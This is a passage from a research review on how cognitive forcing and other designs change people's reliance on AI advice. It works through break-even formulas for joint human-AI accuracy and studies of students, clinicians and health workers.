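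The group with both prompts rated them as more helpful than either of the other prompted groups rated theirs, although their feedback was not significantly more accurate. Participants rated the assumptions prompt as taking the least mental effort, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. If the prompt does work, it takes little effort to use, unlike the Formulate step, which Ashktorab and colleagues' participants found laborious.

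### When reliance stays the same or rises

Some evidence suggests that people take less from an AI when they start their essays without it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, people who got access to the language model late produced arguments that overlapped less with its replies. The researchers suggest that these people had already developed their essays in their own words. They accepted less of the AI's text, but the overlap does not show whether they left out its mistakes or its good ideas.

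Other steps have left reliance on texts unchanged. *PaperTrail* describes an interface for scholarly work that links an AI's claims to the evidence for them. Participants edited a draft written by a language model, and their average reliance was 0.73 and 0.75 with the two interfaces compared (p = .31). The display was not a forcing step, since people could ignore it. The reliance score counts only how many words changed, so it would also miss an improvement in which people made the same number of edits but corrected more mistakes.

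In a third study, Nguyen and Do's *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, participants accepted a wrong answer more often after forcing. Vietnamese university students answered a multiple-choice question about a reading passage, for which a language model had written a confident argument for a wrong option. One group saw this argument immediately. Another answered first, then saw the argument and answered again. A third group did the same, with guidance on how to approach the passage.

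| | Students | Right option, before AI | Right option, final | AI's wrong option, before AI | AI's wrong option, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI's answer at once | 49 | – | 45% | – | 35% |
| Answered first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 40% | 64% |
| Answered first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 23% | 53% |

Of the 48 students in the two commit-first groups who had not already chosen the AI's option, at least 19 switched to it. Students who saw the AI's answer immediately chose that option about as often as the other students had before seeing any advice (35% versus 33%). The AI's answer therefore seems to have had little influence on them, perhaps because many did not read it closely. Committing first appears to have made the advice harder to ignore, as it may have in the face-matching experiment.

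Nguyen and Do attribute the switches to students' discomfort at disagreeing with an AI they saw as an authority. Students' confidence in their answers did not change significantly when they switched, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI had not really persuaded them. A simpler explanation is that asking students to answer again right after showing them a different answer suggests that their first was wrong.

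The study is small, and the result may be specific to its single question. Students were told to join a group by choosing the top option in a shuffled list, which left the groups uneven and allowed students to pick a different option. Because the AI was always wrong, the study measured F but not H. If the AI had been right, the same readiness to switch would have raised the students' scores.

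## When accepting less advice raises or lowers joint accuracy

Accepting less advice raises joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, when people reject wrong advice and keep their own right answers more often than they reject right advice and keep their own wrong ones, and lowers it when the reverse is true. Cognitive forcing usually leads to some of both, so its effect depends on how often each happens.

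### The break-even condition

Berger and colleagues give a formula for joint accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person working alone is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability a. If they agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, she accepts right advice at the rate H and wrong advice at the rate F. Both rates count only disagreements, as in Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance. Then

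joint accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H.

The first term covers cases where both the person and the AI are right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and she rejects the advice, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and she accepts it. If both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer, so the joint answer is wrong too.

Take a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 45, only the person on 15, only the AI on 30, and neither on 10. Forcing can change the result only on the 15 and the 30. It therefore raises joint accuracy only if

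p × (1 − a) × (fall in F) > (1 − p) × a × (fall in H).

Joint accuracy rises only if the fall in F divided by the fall in H is greater than the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. The odds are 3 to 1 for this AI and 1.5 to 1 for this person, so F must fall more than twice as far as H. If the AI is right 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1, and F must fall about 13 times as far as H.

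The table applies the formula to the three users from the earlier example, assuming each would be right 60% of the time alone. Before forcing, each accepts 93% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Forcing makes User A better at judging advice, makes User B stricter, and leads User C to ignore some advice at random.

| AI's accuracy | Break-even ratio (fall in F to fall in H) | Joint accuracy before forcing | User A | User B | User C |
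|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 63% | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| 75% | 2 | 76% | 81% | 75% | 70% |
| 95% | 12.7 | 93% | 94% | 86% | 80% |

User B's F falls by 32 points and his H by 20, a ratio of 1.6. Joint accuracy rises if the AI is no more accurate than he is, falls slightly if the AI is right 75% of the time, and falls by almost seven points if it is right 95% of the time.

With the best AI, even User A gains only one point, because the user would be right and the AI wrong on only three questions in 100. Eliminating overreliance would add 2.4 points, and a fall in H of more than about six points would cancel that gain.

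If the person is more accurate than the AI, the ratio is below 1, and accepting less advice can raise joint accuracy even when the person can't tell good advice from bad. For example, if the person is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time, ignoring advice at random, as User C does, would raise joint accuracy by about four percentage points.

The ratio also determines how strict a person should be. In the signal detection model with equally wide curves, the best acceptance threshold is

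c = −ln(ratio) / d'.

Before forcing, the three users had a d' of 0.66 and a c of −1.17. With the 75% AI, the best c is −1.05, so they were already accepting about the right amount of advice, and becoming much stricter lowers User B's accuracy. With an AI as accurate as the users, the best c is zero, so the same change raises his accuracy. With the 95% AI, the best c is about −3.8, which means accepting practically all advice. Forcing that only makes people stricter can therefore help only those who were accepting too much advice from their AI.

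### Correlated errors and more than two options

The formula assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, but in practice both tend to do worse on the same cases. Suppose that in the example with the 75% AI, both are right on 50 questions instead of 45. Then only the person is right on 10 questions instead of 15, and only the AI is right on 25 instead of 30. Both numbers fall by five, so the break-even ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. Whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two, shared mistakes make it harder for forcing to raise joint accuracy. An experimenter who has recorded first answers can avoid the assumption by counting the questions that only the person got right and those that only the AI got right.

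The assumption of two options matters too, because with more options the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and rejecting the advice then gains nothing. The formula still works as an approximation if F counts only cases where the person's first answer was right, which makes F equal to 1 − RSR. The formula also leaves out people who switch to a third answer or abandon an answer that the AI shares.

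### When one kind of error costs more

So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. The main defence of forcing that only lowers acceptance is that accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If a wrong acceptance costs k times as much as a wrong rejection, forcing pays when

k > break-even ratio × (fall in H / fall in F).

If H and F fall by the same amount, k must be above 2 for the 75% AI and above 13 for the 95% AI. For User B, whose F falls further than his H, the thresholds are only 1.25 for the 75% AI but about 8 for the 95% AI. For User C, they are 2.3 and 15. The defence is therefore easy to accept when the adviser is mediocre, but when the adviser is excellent it requires a large difference in harm, which designers would have to justify for the particular decision.

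In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa et al. (2025) tested four chatbot personas with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. They argue that rejecting a correct answer does less harm than acting on a wrong one, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the system has at worst failed to help, while a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

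The persona that did best in their study also raised H, so their results did not need this defence. In total, across both kinds of question, workers followed 18 of 33 wrong answers from a neutral chatbot but only two of 25 from one that spoke like the health department. They followed 84% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 90% of the official one's. Some workers said that the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. The counts are small, but the pattern resembles User A's.

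The argument about falling back on usual care also has a gap. The formula counts a wrong rejection only when the person's own answer is wrong, so usual care has failed in these cases. A patient with melanoma goes untreated whether the dermatologist calls the mole harmless and overrules an AI that calls it cancer, or suspects cancer until the AI persuades her that the mole is harmless. The harm depends on which mistake was made about the mole, not on whether it began with the doctor or the AI.

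For k to be well above 1, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice must lead to different kinds of mistake. This is plausible if rejecting advice usually means waiting or asking a supervisor and the AI's errors are mostly recommendations to do something risky, but not if doing nothing is the dangerous choice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports a 2025 study that randomised 259 clinicians making decisions about treating acute respiratory failure. One group saw inaccurate AI predictions, while the other relied on their own judgement because the system withheld those predictions. Withholding them does what an ideal forcing step would do, because clinicians cannot accept advice they do not see. Treatment accuracy was 50% with the inaccurate predictions and 55% when they were withheld, which was still lower than clinicians achieved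 without AI. When the system gave no prediction, clinicians were also more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention, so a small gain in accuracy can come with a shift towards a more harmful error.

A doctor who misses an abnormality may even face more legal risk after disagreeing with the AI than after agreeing with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. When the AI had missed a brain bleed too, half of them sided with the patient. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did. Among jurors who were told how often the AI wrongly gives the all-clear, only a third sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed.

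Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, they asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 248 German physicians rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31 on a seven-point scale), as did members of the public in the United States and Germany. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable. Doctors' legal risk doesn't measure harm to patients, but these results are a reason not to assume that caution towards AI protects the person who makes the decision.

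If one kind of mistake is worse, designers can also adjust the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that designers can choose how a model trades false positives against false negatives, which is difficult to do with people. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing cancers can set the model to flag more moles. Making doctors more reluctant to accept its advice would lead them to overrule correct warnings as well as false ones.

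### What ten datasets imply for adding friction

The break-even condition shows how much F has to fall, and Berger and colleagues' ten datasets give an idea of how much it can fall. Two involve diagnosing skin lesions, two classifying growths seen during colonoscopy, and two judging whether book and beer reviews are positive. The other four involve spotting fake hotel reviews, fake videos and false headlines, and predicting rearrest.

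As described earlier, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its advice in 34% of those. Only the person was right in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. The break-even ratio is therefore 21 to 13, or about 1.6. It would have been about 1.5 if people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, so their mistakes overlapped slightly more than chance would produce.

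| Share of all cases | People got it right | People got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right (21%) | 7 points | 14 points |
| Only the person was right (13%) | 10 points | 3 points |

Wrong acceptances lowered these people's accuracy by less than three points, and wrong rejections lowered it by about 14. A forcing step that stopped every wrong acceptance and no right ones would raise accuracy by less than three points. One that made people ignore the AI would also prevent those errors, but would lose the seven points they gained from right advice. Their threshold for acceptance was far above the best one for their d' of about 0.4, and accepting all the advice would have raised joint accuracy from about 74% to the AI's own 77%. Friction that made people stricter would have lowered accuracy for most of them.

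The averages have weaknesses. In six of the datasets, the same people answered with and without AI, and in several of those they recorded an answer just before seeing the advice, which may have contributed to their reluctance to accept it. For the other datasets, Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing groups and entered a rate of zero whenever everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. There was no advice to reject in these cases, so the 34% is probably somewhat too low. Acceptance would still need to be far higher for overreliance to be the larger problem.

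On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance and the AI was far more accurate, so they needed to take more advice to improve. On the book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%) and their threshold for accepting advice was already nearly neutral, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad could have helped them much.

Underreliance was also the larger problem in a study of teams answering questions with AI help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and that it misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first. A forcing step would have had very little overreliance to remove. But when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time, which suggests that agreement between AI systems would be a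 better trigger for caution than disagreement between a person and one AI.

### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which no one has to judge advice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers the question, and the majority answer is used. The first person commits to an answer, as in commit-first forcing, but cannot revise it.

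They simulated this procedure with the answers of people who had worked without AI, trying every possible pair. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points with the datasets pooled. For the beer reviews, the gain was too small to be credible. The procedure also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from the hotel reviews, where a second person's accuracy was close to chance.

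When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice directly. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary advice to both poor discrimination and too little use of advice, but their averages mainly support the second cause. Discrimination (d') was about 0.5 for the second person and 0.4 for the advised person, while the threshold for accepting advice (c) fell from 0.6 to −0.3. A second opinion seems to work largely because the second person has no answer of their own to defend. It lowers the threshold, whereas most forcing steps raise it.

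It does not suit every task. If errors are independent, the second person is right as often as any other person, so

joint accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p.

When people and the AI are each right 75% of the time, this method is right 84% of the time, better than either alone. When people are right 60% of the time and the AI 95%, it is right 82% of the time, 13 points below the AI alone. The companion paper on the confirmation tree finds that the method cannot beat both the AI and a majority of three people when human and AI answers are highly correlated.

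The method also requires a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, whereas a forcing step takes only the first person's time. How much the second person helps depends on their skill. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the least accurate people gained 17 points over ordinary advice, and the most accurate gained 5.6. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, people did one to three points worse.

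### Physicians and a language model that cites its sources

The ten datasets mostly involve older AI systems that give only a verdict. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a newer system, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question first alone, then saw the model's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

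The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, and only one physician did worse with it than without it. They switched to right advice in 64.3% of cases when they had been wrong (RAIR), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases when they had been right and the model wrong (RSR). These rates give a d' of about 0.7 and a c of about zero, so the physicians distinguished right advice from wrong moderately well and had little or no overall tendency to accept or reject it. The d' is somewhat higher than in the ten datasets, but Chanda and colleagues had only 48 decisions for calculating RSR, which has a confidence interval of 51% to 78%.

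Their counts allow the break-even condition to be applied without assuming independence. Out of 736 decisions, only the model was right in 171 and only the physician in 48. To avoid lowering joint accuracy, a reduction in the rate of wrong acceptance would therefore have to be at least 3.6 times as large as the reduction in the rate of right acceptance. Assuming independence would have given a ratio of 2.9, so shared mistakes made the condition harder to meet here too. The physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and failed to adopt right advice 61 times, which lowered it by 8.3. The model alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the physicians were with its help. The formula's assumption that people keep an answer the AI shares was close to true, since the physicians abandoned only six of 473 such answers.

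Citations had a strong influence on which advice the physicians took.

| | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Kept right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| No citation seemed to support the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Seeing a citation that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians much more willing to accept both good and bad advice. The change in c is about six standard errors, while the fall in d' is little more than one, so their threshold for accepting advice shifted, but it is unclear whether they also got worse at telling good advice from bad. The cue had some value, because the model was right more often when a citation seemed to support it. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing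 the answer, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did.

This pattern makes it hard to target forcing where it would raise accuracy. Physicians accepted wrong advice most often when a citation seemed to support it, but in those disagreements the model was right and the physician wrong five times as often as the reverse. To raise accuracy there, forcing would have to lower the acceptance rate for wrong advice by more than five times as many percentage points as the rate for right advice. When no citation seemed to support the answer, the model was right only twice as often as the physician, but physicians already rejected 92% of the wrong advice. Always following the model in those 75 cases would have made them right in 50 instead of 40.

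The physicians had already gone through two forcing steps, committing to an answer and then evaluating each source before deciding again. Chanda and colleagues suggest that designers test systems that require an explicit check before a physician revises an answer. Rating the sources was close to such a check, but it did not protect physicians when the passage looked convincing. A more useful check might have physicians identify which sentence rules out their own first answer. The study had no group that skipped the ratings, so we can't tell whether rating the sources helped, did nothing or made wrong answers more persuasive.

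Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations experimentally, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have differed in other ways. Part of the rise in accuracy may come from a second look at each question. They ran the adviser on Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers. The same system reached 93% accuracy with GPT-5 on their larger set of benchmark questions. If physicians' accuracy stayed the same and errors were independent, an adviser that accurate would raise the break-even ratio from 2.9 to 5.5.

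### Forcing only some decisions

Forcing is more likely to raise joint accuracy if designers use it only where people accept advice too readily. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with a ten-second pause before the decision, which appeared only when a person had just rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. Laypeople answered two-option science questions. Alone, they were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time. If errors were independent, the break-even ratio was only about 1.2, close to the best case for forcing. The pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not correct underreliance.

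Trust in the AI was a reasonable guide to who needed slowing down. In a separate task in the same research, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Making everyone pause would have slowed down many people who were already rejecting too much advice. But the researchers could not predict trust accurately from behaviour alone, so a real system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which helped their trust follow the AI's performance, whereas doctors and loan officers seldom get such quick feedback at work.

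Forcing on every decision may do more harm over time than a short experiment can detect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own views. Their acceptance fell less when the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions, but people who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less advice in that case.

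The experiment did not test forcing, but a forcing step adds to the effort that Wolczynski and colleagues blame for the decline. If the decline also occurs with forcing, H will keep falling after F has levelled off, and a step that leaves accuracy unchanged in a twenty-minute study could lower it over months of use.
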